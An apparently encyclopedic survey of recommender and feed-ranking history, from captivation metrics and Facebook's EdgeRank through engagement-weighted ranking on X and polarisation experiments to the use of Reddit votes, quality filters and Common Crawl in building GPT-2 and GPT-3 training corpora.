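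Seaver studied developers of music recommenders in the United States between 2011 and 2016, when many of them were losing confidence in root-mean-square error (RMSE). In experiments, people had given the same item different ratings on different days, which limited how accurate any prediction could be. Surveys had shown that, beyond a certain point, smaller errors did not make users more satisfied. Streaming services could also record when someone skipped a song or stopped a film halfway. Developers came to see this data as more reliable than star ratings, and they had far more of it. GroupLens had already recorded how many seconds readers spent on each article, but its first version did not use these times to make predictions.

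Seaver uses the term "captivation metrics" for the measures that replaced RMSE, such as the number of people who use a service each day or the length of a visit. The chief scientist of a music service told him in an interview that a new listener has no history to base predictions on, so the service plays hits. "I'm just trying to get you hooked," he said. Listeners who stay leave more data about themselves, which the service can use to tailor its choices to them more closely.

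Because developers often talked of hooking and capturing people, Seaver turned to anthropologists' studies of animal traps. In 1900 Otis Mason, a curator at the Smithsonian, defined a trap as an invention for inducing animals to "commit incarceration, self-arrest, or suicide". A hunter has to know what the animal likes and how it behaves, because the trap works only if the animal walks in. Seaver argues that this makes it hard to separate persuasion from force, although companies often defend their designs by insisting that users are free to leave. He also describes infrastructure as a trap in slow motion, which gradually surrounds people and both holds them and gives them somewhere to live. He does not think people could live outside all such traps, and would rather see them put to better uses.

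Seaver's evidence shows how developers talk and what they measure, but not how well their systems retain users, some of whom do cancel their subscriptions. The developers also treated long use as a sign of satisfaction. Sometimes it is, but listening time doesn't distinguish someone who loves the music from someone who left it playing in an empty room. Huang (2024), reviewing Seaver's later book on the subject, notes that developers want to help their users while knowing that their algorithms maximise engagement.

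### The News Feed and its score

Facebook began in 2004 as a collection of profiles. People who wanted to know what a friend was doing had to visit that friend's page. The News Feed gathered friends' updates on one page. Fortune (2016) reports that a team of three built it in about nine months and launched it late on 5 September 2006.

Many users hated News Feed. Sam Teller, writing in *The Harvard Crimson* the following week, described a "not-so-small revolt" in which the largest protest group had 284,000 members within about a day. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, recalled that about a million people eventually joined a group that threatened to leave, in a statement reprinted in Domain-b's *One million threatened to quit Facebook when News Feed appeared* (2016). Teller pointed out that all the information in the feed had been available before. But the feed showed a change of relationship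 status to every friend, when previously only those who looked for it would have seen it. The feed also announced when people joined groups, which helped the protest spread.

In 2010 Facebook told software developers how it ordered the feed. Its score, EdgeRank, treated each post or photograph as an object and each interaction with it as an edge. Posting the object created the first edge, and every like, comment or tag added another. For each edge, the formula multiplied three numbers together:

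- **Affinity** measured how often the viewer interacted with the person who had created the edge.
- **Weight** depended on the type of interaction, so that a comment could count for more than a like.
- **Time decay** reduced the value of older edges.

The score was the sum of these products over all the edges. Suppose Ben posted a photograph this morning, and Ana's sister commented on it an hour ago. Ana rarely looks at Ben's page, so his post might contribute 0.4 × 1.0 × 0.5, or 0.2, to the photograph's score in her feed. Her sister's comment might contribute 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65, which is most of the score. Everwas' *EdgeRank, the Facebook Newsfeed Algorithm* (2010), a blog post, concluded that the first people to comment influence who sees a post next. For example, if school friends comment first, the post spreads among school friends.

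These numbers are invented, because Facebook published the form of the score without the values. It also replaced the score soon afterwards. In MarTech's August 2013 article *EdgeRank Is Dead*, Lars Backstrom, who managed News Feed ranking, said the company had stopped using the name EdgeRank internally about two and a half years earlier. The new system used machine learning and had as many as 100,000 weights, though affinity, type of interaction and time were still among its factors. Facebook reported that month that about 1,500 posts were eligible for a person's feed on an average visit.

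Facebook also tested showing several posts by the same person in chronological order, regardless of their scores. It shelved the idea because people engaged less, as Backstrom explained in Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*. By then the feed already depended on the sort of measure Seaver describes.

### How the Like button reached other websites

Facebook added the Like button to its own pages in 2009. Clicking it was easier than writing a comment, so many more people left a reaction that software could count. In April 2010 the company offered the button to other websites. A newspaper could add it to articles with a few lines of code and get free publicity, because each reader who clicked it would send the article to friends' feeds.

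Facebook gained information even when nobody clicked the button. The reader's browser fetched the button from Facebook's servers each time it loaded the article, and Facebook learned from the request which page the reader was on. If the reader had logged in to Facebook on the same computer, Facebook could use a cookie, a small file that identifies a browser, to connect the visit to a name.

In 2007 Facebook had tried a cruder programme, Beacon, which let outside shops report customers' purchases to their friends' feeds, often before the customers understood what was happening. Facebook closed Beacon after protests and a lawsuit. The Like button lasted much longer, staying on outside websites until 2026, perhaps because people had to click it before their friends saw anything, and could not see it collecting data about their visits.

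In *The like economy* (2013), Carolin Gerlitz and Anne Helmond place Facebook's Like button in a history of what websites have counted. In the 1990s, websites counted hits, or visits to a page. Search engines then made links valuable, and Facebook did the same for likes. Any search engine can count the links on public pages, but Facebook stores likes in its own database and decides how much of it outsiders may see. In Gerlitz and Helmond's account, Facebook spreads the production of data across the Web while bringing the data back to itself.

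Gerlitz and Helmond also examine how the Like button adds different feelings to the same count, since people may click it out of amusement, sympathy or politeness. Facebook offered no button for disapproval, which suited advertisers and made it easier for people to pass things on than to object to them. Gerlitz and Helmond have firm evidence of how the data flowed, because anyone can inspect the code on a web page. It is harder to establish how much money the likes earned, because Facebook did not publish what they contributed to its advertising sales.

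Helmond named platformization in *The Platformization of the Web* (2015), which describes how the platform became the dominant model for both the technology and the economics of the social Web. Platforms extend into other websites through buttons, logins and embedded videos, and get those websites to prepare their data for the platform's use. Facebook, for instance, asked site owners to add labels that its software could use to identify whether a page was about a film, a restaurant or a news story.

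Helmond gives three technical reasons why this was so easy by 2010. Web developers had learned to store content separately from its layout, so the same video could appear on many sites. They had also begun to build pages from modules they could copy from elsewhere. Finally, companies had opened their databases through application programming interfaces, or APIs, which let one program request data from another under rules the database owner sets. Helmond shares Marc Andreessen's view that a platform must be programmable, so she holds that a social network becomes a platform when it offers an API.

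Her account is strongest on what platforms made technically possible. Some services depended on platforms more than others. A newspaper could remove the Like button in minutes, while a game that ran inside Facebook could not exist without Facebook.

### Engineered connections and invisible posts

In *The Culture of Connectivity* (2013), a history of Facebook, Twitter, Flickr, YouTube and Wikipedia, the Dutch media scholar José van Dijck distinguishes two meanings of being connected. People join these services for "connectedness", such as keeping in touch with a cousin abroad. The companies turn these relationships into data and use the data to produce more connections, which she calls "connectivity". When Facebook suggests "people you may know", it presents a calculation from the social graph as a fact about someone's social life. Van Dijck therefore objects to the claim that these companies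 merely make the Web social. They encode social activities into software, which then affects what people do, for example by labelling colleagues, relatives and strangers all as "friends".

She does not treat users as helpless, and the protests against the News Feed and Beacon show that they could resist. Facebook closed Beacon, but it kept the News Feed with some added privacy controls, and most of the protesters continued to use the site.

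Taina Bucher (2012) argues in *Want to be on the top?* that people on Facebook live with "the constant possibility of disappearing", since the software that selects posts for the feed may show theirs to nobody. To stay visible they have to keep posting, commenting and attracting comments, which is also what the company wants from them. Her argument reverses a model that critics of surveillance had often applied to the Internet, the French philosopher Michel Foucault's account of the panopticon. The panopticon is an eighteenth-century prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, so they behave as if one always is. According to The Society Pages, a sociology site, Bucher put a post's chance of reaching the "Top News" version of friends' feeds at about 12 percent.

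That figure came from her own Facebook account, so it cannot be generalised to all users. The score she analysed was also out of date, since according to Backstrom, Facebook had replaced EdgeRank more than a year before her article appeared. Her argument still holds, because the newer system also showed only a selection of posts and favoured those that attracted reactions.

Gillespie's *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014) widened the question from Facebook to every system that selects what is relevant to the public. It compares these systems to newspaper editors, whose choices people also have to trust without seeing how they were made. Editors rely on the authority of trained experts, while companies present an algorithm as impartial because no person intervenes. Gillespie shows how much people have decided before an algorithm runs. For example, Amazon's sales rankings looked like a plain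 count of sales, but they left out books classified as adult. In 2009 a classification mistake removed more than 57,000 books from the rankings, including many on gay themes.

Gillespie also describes "calculated publics". When Amazon tells a shopper what "customers like you" have bought, it refers to a group whose members have never met and do not know that they belong to it. Nobody outside Amazon can check who is in the group. Users also adjust to the algorithms, for instance by adding hashtags so that software can sort their posts. The software then learns from behaviour that it has already influenced, much as clicks on a search engine partly reflect the order of its results.

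### Whether users knew

Bucher and Gillespie both assume that people respond to algorithms, so it matters how many people knew that the News Feed had one. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2015) found that 25 of the 40 Facebook users they studied (62.5 percent) did not know that Facebook filtered their feeds at all. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the result does not establish whether most Facebook users were unaware, but it does make it unlikely that nearly everyone knew.

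Motahhare Eslami and her colleagues then built a tool called FeedVis, which showed participants their filtered feed beside a list of everything their friends had posted. Those who had not known about the filter were often surprised and angry. They were most upset to find that posts by close friends and family were missing. Some had noticed before the study that they no longer saw anything from a particular friend, but had assumed the friend had chosen to stop sharing things with them.

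This complicates Bucher's argument, since people cannot fear a filter they have never heard of. Her threat of invisibility better describes people who depended on reaching an audience. By late 2012, businesses with Facebook pages had noticed that their posts were reaching fewer people, and they accused the company of changing the algorithm. Facebook held a press briefing in response. Many ordinary users had an experience closer to the one van Dijck describes, mistaking a result of the software's filtering for a fact about a friendship.

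By the end of the study, most participants were satisfied with what Facebook had chosen for them. When Eslami and her colleagues contacted them again two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with their feeds as they had been before they learned of the filter. They also used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it. Some had begun to choose their likes and comments with the algorithm in mind.

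## 2016 to 2026: feeds that recommend posts by strangers

In 2015, Facebook's News Feed still showed mainly posts from users' friends and pages they followed. Over the next ten years, the largest services came to fill much of their feeds with posts by strangers. These interest-based feeds show whatever the platform predicts will interest the viewer, whether or not the viewer follows the author. YouTube already recommended videos this way. TikTok, which launched internationally in 2018, showed users such a feed when they opened the app, and its rivals then adopted similar feeds. According to Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, Mark Zuckerberg expected that by 2023 more than 30 percent of the items in Facebook and Instagram feeds would come from accounts the viewer had not befriended or followed.

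### Candidates first, then ranking

A feed that includes posts by strangers has far more to choose from. Facebook's feed of 2013 chose among about 1,500 posts per visit, but an interest-based feed can draw on everything on the service. By early 2020, people were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. If one careful prediction took a thousandth of a second, a single computer could assess a thousand videos for a viewer in a second, but would need more than 11 days to assess a billion. Large platforms therefore make a rough selection first, then choose carefully from what remains.

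The rough selection is called candidate generation. It commonly uses a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values. The network turns each viewer and each item into a list of numbers, much like the factors in the Netflix Prize. Software then looks for items whose numbers are close to the viewer's, without checking every item. In the second stage, ranking, a slower and more detailed model scores the hundreds or thousands of candidates that remain. As Brookings explains, platforms also screen out posts that break their rules, and after ranking they usually apply a few hand-written rules, for instance to avoid showing several posts in a row by the same person.

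A post can therefore fail to appear either because it was never a candidate or because it scored too low. Introna and Nissenbaum had described the same two risks for web pages.

YouTube engineers Covington and Adams (2016) described their version of the design in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. One neural network found candidate videos, and another ranked them by predicting how long people would watch. YouTube had stopped favouring clicks in 2012, because a misleading title can attract clicks from people who leave within seconds. Suppose 10 percent of the people who see one video's title click on it and watch for an average of 30 seconds, while 4 percent click on another and watch for an average of five minutes. The first video gets more clicks, but people watch it for an average of only 3 seconds per time YouTube shows it, compared with 12 seconds for the second.

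To predict that figure, the engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of an event. They weighted each click by the time the person then spent watching, as outlined in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a blog post about the paper. If YouTube shows the second video 100 times and 4 people click, the ordinary odds of a click are 4 to 96. If those 4 people watch for 20 minutes in total, the weighted odds are 20 minutes to 96, or about 0.21 minutes, close to the true average of 0.20 minutes per showing. The weighted odds stay close to the average as long as few people click.

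TikTok's app makes watching time especially easy to record. It plays one full-screen video at a time until the viewer swipes to the next, so every swipe records how long the viewer watched that video, even if they never press a button. TikTok also predicts likes and comments, according to 2021 press reports based on an internal document.

### One score from many predictions

Most large feeds now combine several predictions about each post. In its basic form, the score is a weighted sum:

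S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the probability that this viewer will react in a particular way, such as liking or replying to the post. Each w is the weight the platform gives that reaction. This score can rank a post that nobody has seen yet, whereas EdgeRank added up past reactions.

Suppose a ranking formula gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 20. If a viewer has a 10 percent chance of liking a post and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, the post scores (1 × 0.10) + (20 × 0.01), or 0.30. A second post with chances of 5 percent and 3 percent scores 0.05 + 0.60, or 0.65, so it ranks higher even though the viewer is half as likely to like it. These weights favor posts that people feel they have to answer. The formula counts a reply to an insult the same as a reply to a question about a broken dishwasher.

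Twitter made the actual weights in its ranking formula public in March 2023, when it released much of its code. A reply earned 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). A reply was therefore worth 27 likes, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that a reply the post's author then engaged with was worth 150. The formula also gave a high weight to predicted signs of dislike, such as a click on "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this because people could use that option to improve their own feeds.

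The model learns the predictions from past behaviour, but the company chooses the weights. Li and Gao call prediction a forecasting task and the choice of weights a judgement by the platform. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, which is still ten times that of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the new weights, reports that X also gives 0.004 points for each predicted second of reading time, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

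Pan Li and Shuang Gao think the deeper problem is adding the reactions together, since enough of one can make up for the lack of another. In the example above, a post with a 70 percent chance of a like and no chance of a reply would score 0.70 and rank above both of the others. They regard likes and reposts as quick reactions and replies as more thoughtful ones. In a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, they compared posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0 percent of the engagement with posts that linked to unreliable sources and 46.4 percent of the engagement with posts that linked to reliable ones. When they rebuilt Twitter's algorithm in a simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce exposure to unreliable sources and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies or quotations reduced that exposure more.

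The simulation is useful for comparing formulas, but X has not tried the rule on real users. The approach also assumes that replies are thoughtful, which is doubtful for replies to politicians' posts, so a rule that requires replies could favour quarrels.

Outsiders cannot reproduce X's feed, even with the code X has published. Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer worked backwards from the feed through about 615,000 lines of code that X had released by 2025. For each visit, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the viewer follows and from others. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the public code relies on a model, list or setting that X did not publish. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts by unfollowed accounts by 0.75, but X can override that number without any publicly visible change. X also uses its language model, Grok, to label posts for moderation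 and ranking, and keeps its instructions to Grok secret.

In January 2026 X released a newer system. Its engineers wrote in xAI's *x algorithm* that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and left the predictions to one model based on Grok. People still set the weight given to each prediction.

### Experiments on feeds

Many people suspected that engagement scores were making politics more hostile. Researchers tested this by changing people's feeds and measuring outcomes such as affective polarisation, the dislike of people who support another party.

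The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when Andrew Guess and 16 other academics worked with researchers at the company now called Meta. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) summarises the results. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part in a three-month test, in which some of them saw the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the services. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their affective polarisation, views on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly. In a second experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. This did not measurably affect polarisation either, but those users knew less about the news, because more of the reshared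 news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

These studies were the best evidence available for some years, but they don't justify some readers' conclusion that algorithms hardly matter. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the study period, so the comparison group did not have the usual algorithm. Tech Policy Press also pointed out that political attitudes are stable and seldom respond to a short change in a product.

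Twitter's ranking had clearer effects on what people read. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 users recruited in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten newest from accounts that user followed. Participants rated the tweets in mixed order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. By convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. After reading the algorithm's choices, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

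Smitha Milli and her colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see such tweets. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm kept people on the service longer. The developers Seaver interviewed had treated long use as a sign of satisfaction, which seems to be wrong at least for political tweets.

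Asking people what they want also has a drawback. When Milli and her colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test of the feed, run in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter and as it was becoming X. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 1,200 of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed before, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

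Among people who began on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became more conservative than those who stayed on it. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions about policy and current news, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and affective polarisation did not change in either direction. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects on opinion were small by conventional standards but had appeared after only seven weeks.

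For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead left X's algorithm running and reordered its results with a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight things, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that contained at least four. After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group for a week. It moved the flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment, with 727 participants, and added more of them in another, with 529.

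This affected polarisation, measured by how warmly people felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Tiziano Piccardi and his colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike. The estimates are uncertain, since the margin of error for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The team found no significant change in how much people used X, liked posts or reposted them, although an effect too small for the experiment to detect could still matter to a company that depends on advertising.

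### Why the findings on polarisation differ

Some of the disagreement comes from when the researchers asked their questions. Milli and her colleagues asked people about the other side right after each tweet, whereas Guess's and Gauthier's teams asked about politics in general weeks later, when feelings may have faded. In Piccardi's experiments, people who saw fewer flagged posts reported less anger while using the feed but showed no significant difference in emotions in the survey afterwards.

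The experiments also changed different things. Returning to chronological order changes the whole feed, and the changes may offset each other. On Facebook, it showed people more political posts but fewer uncivil posts. Piccardi's team cut exposure to hostile political posts by 91 percent, during an election campaign and among people who already saw a fair amount of politics. It is not surprising that this changed feelings about the other party when switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not. The two results are compatible if hostile posts affect people but the algorithmic and chronological feeds differ too little in how many they contain.

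Germain Gauthier and his colleagues have another explanation of why switching the algorithm off does so little to political opinions. The algorithm introduces people to new accounts, and they follow some of them. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it helped them find. This could explain why the Meta experiments found no change in opinions. It does not explain the lack of change in affective polarisation on X, because switching the algorithm on did not change it either. People who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently from those who don't, for reasons that age and education do not capture.

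All of these experiments compared individuals on a service where the algorithm still ranked posts for almost everyone else. If writers have learned that angry posts reach more people, the chronological feed will be angrier too, and comparing the two feeds will underestimate the effect of ranking. Milli and colleagues mention this limit in their study. Nobody has yet run an experiment that changes the feed for a whole country and measures how people's writing changes.

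### New names for social media

In the 2000s, scholars used the term "networked publics" for the groups that people formed by befriending and following one another. In *TikTok and the algorithmic transformation of social media publics*, Paolo Gerbaudo (2026) argues that TikTok has made the term out of date. He describes "clustered publics", which software assembles from people who behave alike. People in a cluster mostly don't know they are in one, whereas members of a network can see who else belongs to it and can leave. On his account, "social" now means having statistically similar interests, and follower count is a poor guide to how many people will see someone's next video.

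These clusters resemble Gillespie's calculated publics, but Amazon used its groups of similar customers to help sell products, whereas TikTok's clusters determine most of what people see. Gerbaudo's sharp contrast works less well for some of his own examples. He includes BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books, among the communities to which the software assigns people, but those who post there add the hashtag themselves, and many viewers search for it.

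The American scholar danah boyd, who helped to establish the idea of networked publics, also wants to replace the term "social media". In *Social Media Is Now Parasocial Media*, boyd (2026) argues that people now scroll far more than they post. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used "parasocial" in 1956 for the one-sided closeness that television viewers feel to a presenter who does not know they exist. boyd thinks this has become the usual relationship between users and the influencers in their feeds. People can still write for 15 friends, she says, but "it’s not clear that they will see what we post" (quoted in Sippey, 2026, *Social Media is Now Parasocial Media*).

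The two diagnoses are hard to reconcile. A parasocial bond requires a viewer to return to the same person many times, but a feed that gives little weight to followers may show someone an entertaining stranger once and never again. Both happen on TikTok, and saying which is more common would require data on how often people see the same creators. Neither Gerbaudo nor boyd set out to measure that, since both were mainly proposing concepts.

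In *Towards a Post-Social Media Studies* (2026), Petter Törnberg and Richard Rogers argue that "social media" has split into platforms that broadcast by algorithm, semi-private groups, and conversations with AI chatbots, and that each needs its own methods. Counting links between accounts, for example, reveals little about a feed that hardly uses them. Their best-known evidence comes from Meta, which told a US court that people spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent on Instagram looking at posts by friends.

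Meta had good reason to emphasise those figures. The US government was accusing it of monopolising social networking among friends and family, and Meta's defence was that it competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. Meta's motive does not make the figures wrong, but time is only one measure of how people use an app. Someone may open the app to see a photograph of a cousin's baby, even if they look at it for only five seconds.

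In *The Platformization of Everything* (2026), Anne Helmond looks at what happened outside the feeds, where Facebook has now retired the Like button. She argues that platforms keep changing how they expand, and that scholars have weakened her term "platformization" by using it for any kind of digitisation. She now defines it as "transcoding", by which people make an activity "platform-ready". A restaurant digitises its menu by putting it on a website, but it makes its cooking platform-ready when the cook starts to arrange dishes for vertical video and chooses music that is popular on TikTok.

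The end of the button fits the other changes, since a company that ranks posts by how long people watch them can measure that inside its own app and has less need for likes from other websites. Meta still collects data on many of those websites through its advertising tracker, an invisible piece of code that reports visits without a button. Helmond's new definition covers more than her old one. In 2015 a researcher could look for platformization in the code of a web page, but a researcher who wants to know whether a restaurant has changed its cooking for TikTok has to interview its cooks.

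### What "users" make

Posting has declined, and if most people only watch, it is doubtful whether these feeds still distribute user-generated content. Törnberg and Rogers report that posting fell by about half on Facebook and Twitter between 2020 and 2024. The newsletter article *Social Media Is Media Now* cites figures from the British regulator Ofcom showing that the share of UK adults who actively post fell from 61 to 49 percent in a year. But that is still nearly half of UK adults, and Törnberg and Rogers report that 35 percent of US adults post on Facebook. The larger change may be in whose posts the feeds select.

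Gauthier and his colleagues have some of the best data on this, because hundreds of their participants let a browser extension save the first 100 posts in both the chronological and algorithmic versions of their feed. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the algorithmic one. Entertainment accounts supplied 42 percent of the chronological posts and 52 percent of the algorithmic ones. The share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 percent, while the share from news organisations fell from 27 to 11 percent. So the algorithm favoured posts that were already popular, but it did not simply replace amateurs with professionals, since journalists are professionals too and lost the most. The categories describe what an account is about, not whether its owner makes a living from it. The data also come from X, where people post more about politics than on most services.

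How much user-generated content the feeds distribute depends on what "user" means. Here, the term includes the work of a full-time YouTuber with an editor and a sponsor, a teenager's film of a cat, and the AI-made pictures that some accounts post. If "user" means only people who post for their friends, the feeds distribute much less of what users make than they did in 2010. The word now obscures a difference of interests, much as Gillespie found that "platform" did. The teenager and the YouTuber are both users under the same terms of service, but only the YouTuber depends on the feed for an income.

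Professional creators bear most of the risk in this arrangement. They supply their own cameras and time, and a change in ranking can cut their audience overnight, as happened to businesses on Facebook in 2012. They have some advantages over the amateurs of that period. YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators who qualify, and a newcomer on TikTok can reach a large audience without first gaining followers. But creators still face the pressure Bucher described in 2012 to keep making posts that score well, and they now depend on those posts for income.

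People who post nothing still contribute a little work to the feed. When someone watches 40 seconds of a stranger's video before swiping on, the platform uses that viewing time to help choose who sees the video next.

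## 2019 to 2026: platform content and platform ratings become training data

While feeds were filling with posts by strangers, companies began training generative models on copies of what people had published online. These models learn from a very large set of examples, called the training corpus, and then produce new text or images. There were too many examples to choose by hand, so developers relied on choices people had already made on platforms, such as which links they upvoted and which photographs they rated highly.

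The programs that write text are language models. They divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimate how likely each token is to come next. For a text made of the tokens s₁ to sₙ, these estimates multiply to give the probability of the whole:

p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given", so p(s₂ | s₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Suppose a document in the corpus contains the words "the dishwasher will not drain", and the model gives "drain" a probability of 10 percent after the first four words. Training adjusts the model's internal values slightly so that this probability would be higher next time. Nobody has to label the document, because the right answer is the next word. But the model learns to continue whatever kind of text it is trained on most, so its output depends heavily on which documents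 the developers include.

### Pages that Reddit users upvoted

In 2019 OpenAI introduced a language model called GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues describe how they built its training data in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They decided against using Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, because they found many of its documents unintelligible. They wanted pages that people had already filtered, but checking a whole archive by hand would have been too expensive. Instead, they collected the outside pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, the points a post receives from votes. This gave them 45 million links. After they removed duplicates, Wikipedia articles and some poor text, the corpus, which they called WebText, contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

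A new Reddit post starts with one point, so it needed only two more upvotes than downvotes to reach three karma. Radford and his colleagues took the score as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, which documents a later attempt to rebuild the corpus, describes Reddit as providing "decentralized curation by design". But the voting was designed to order a forum's pages, and many users had voted years before GPT-2 existed.

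Most of the text in WebText was written by people other than Reddit's users, and much of it by journalists. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found that the largest sources in a public copy of WebText were news sites such as the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. One percent of the copy's 311,000 domains supplied 75 percent of its documents. Reddit's users judged which pages were worth including. In 2016, 71 percent of those users were men and 59 percent were between 18 and 29.

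### GPT-3 and its quality filter

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced a year later, needed far more text than Reddit's links could supply. Its developers returned to Common Crawl and built a quality filter, a rule or program for selecting which documents enter a corpus. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to distinguish reference texts such as WebText, Wikipedia and books from random Common Crawl pages. The classifier scored each page between 0 and 1, with higher scores for pages that more closely resembled the reference texts.

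The filter then kept some pages at random, with better odds for higher scores. For a page with score s, the procedure amounts to this:

Probability of keeping the page = 1 / (2 − s)⁹

A page that scored 0.9 had a 42 percent chance of passing the filter, and a page that scored 0.5 had a less than 3 percent chance. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 percent.

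OpenAI also showed the model some sources more often than others:

| Source | Tokens held | Share of tokens held | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 billion | 82% | 60% |
| WebText2, an enlarged WebText | 19 billion | 4% | 22% |
| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 13% | 16% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% |

Common Crawl made up over 80 percent of the text OpenAI held for GPT-3, a figure often mistaken for its share of the training. OpenAI trained the model on the average WebText2 passage 2.9 times, but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Reddit votes affected GPT-3 in two ways, by selecting the pages in WebText2 and by helping to define what the filter accepted from Common Crawl.

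The research group EleutherAI relied on Reddit even more when it filtered Common Crawl for *The Pile* (2021), a public corpus. Its classifier's only examples of good text were pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. The group used OpenAI's rule with an exponent of 3, which kept about 24 percent of pages; an exponent of 9 would have kept 6 percent. It chose the exponent to get a corpus of the size it needed, so its quality standard depended partly on how much text it wanted.

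Suchin Gururangan and co-authors rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers to see whose writing would score highest. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was small. A doubling of local house prices went with a rise of one percentage point, and all the school and area characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject mattered more, and among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

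Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter's scores for reliable and unreliable news outlets, so the scores were no guide to accuracy. The filter also tended to rate Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. These results come from a reconstruction of the filter, and they do not measure how it changed GPT-3's output. But they make it hard to treat "quality" as anything more than resemblance to the chosen examples.

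### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Filters can only choose among pages that a crawler has already fetched. Common Crawl is a small American non-profit whose founder, Gil Elbaz, left Google in 2007 because he worried that Google's data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". For most of the archive's history, researchers in many fields used it, and AI developers became the main users only recently. Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. In August 2023 the organisation had a list of 25 billion web addresses and fetched about three billion pages in each crawl.

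To decide which ones, Common Crawl has since 2017 relied mainly on harmonic centrality, a score for how easily other domains can reach a given domain by following links. Its usual formula is:

H(A) = sum of 1/d(B, A) over all other domains B

Here d(B, A) is the number of links on the shortest path from B to A. If 100 domains link directly to a site and another 1,000 can reach it in two steps, its score is 100 + 1,000/2, or 600. Unlike PageRank, the score doesn't depend on how important the linking domains are. Common Crawl is more likely to visit a domain with a high score, and it fetches more of that domain's pages. It also raises the priority of pages it hasn't visited for a while.

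Links thus help determine which pages a model can learn from, before any quality filter runs. Sites that few others link to are less likely to appear in Common Crawl, and about half of the pages in each crawl have appeared in an earlier one. Most of the text is in English. Facebook and other large social networks have long blocked the crawler, so models trained on Common Crawl learned much less from Facebook posts than from the open Web. Newspapers such as *The New York Times* have begun to block it too. The engineer told Baack that it is "absolutely not true" that Common Crawl contains the entire Web, as is commonly claimed.

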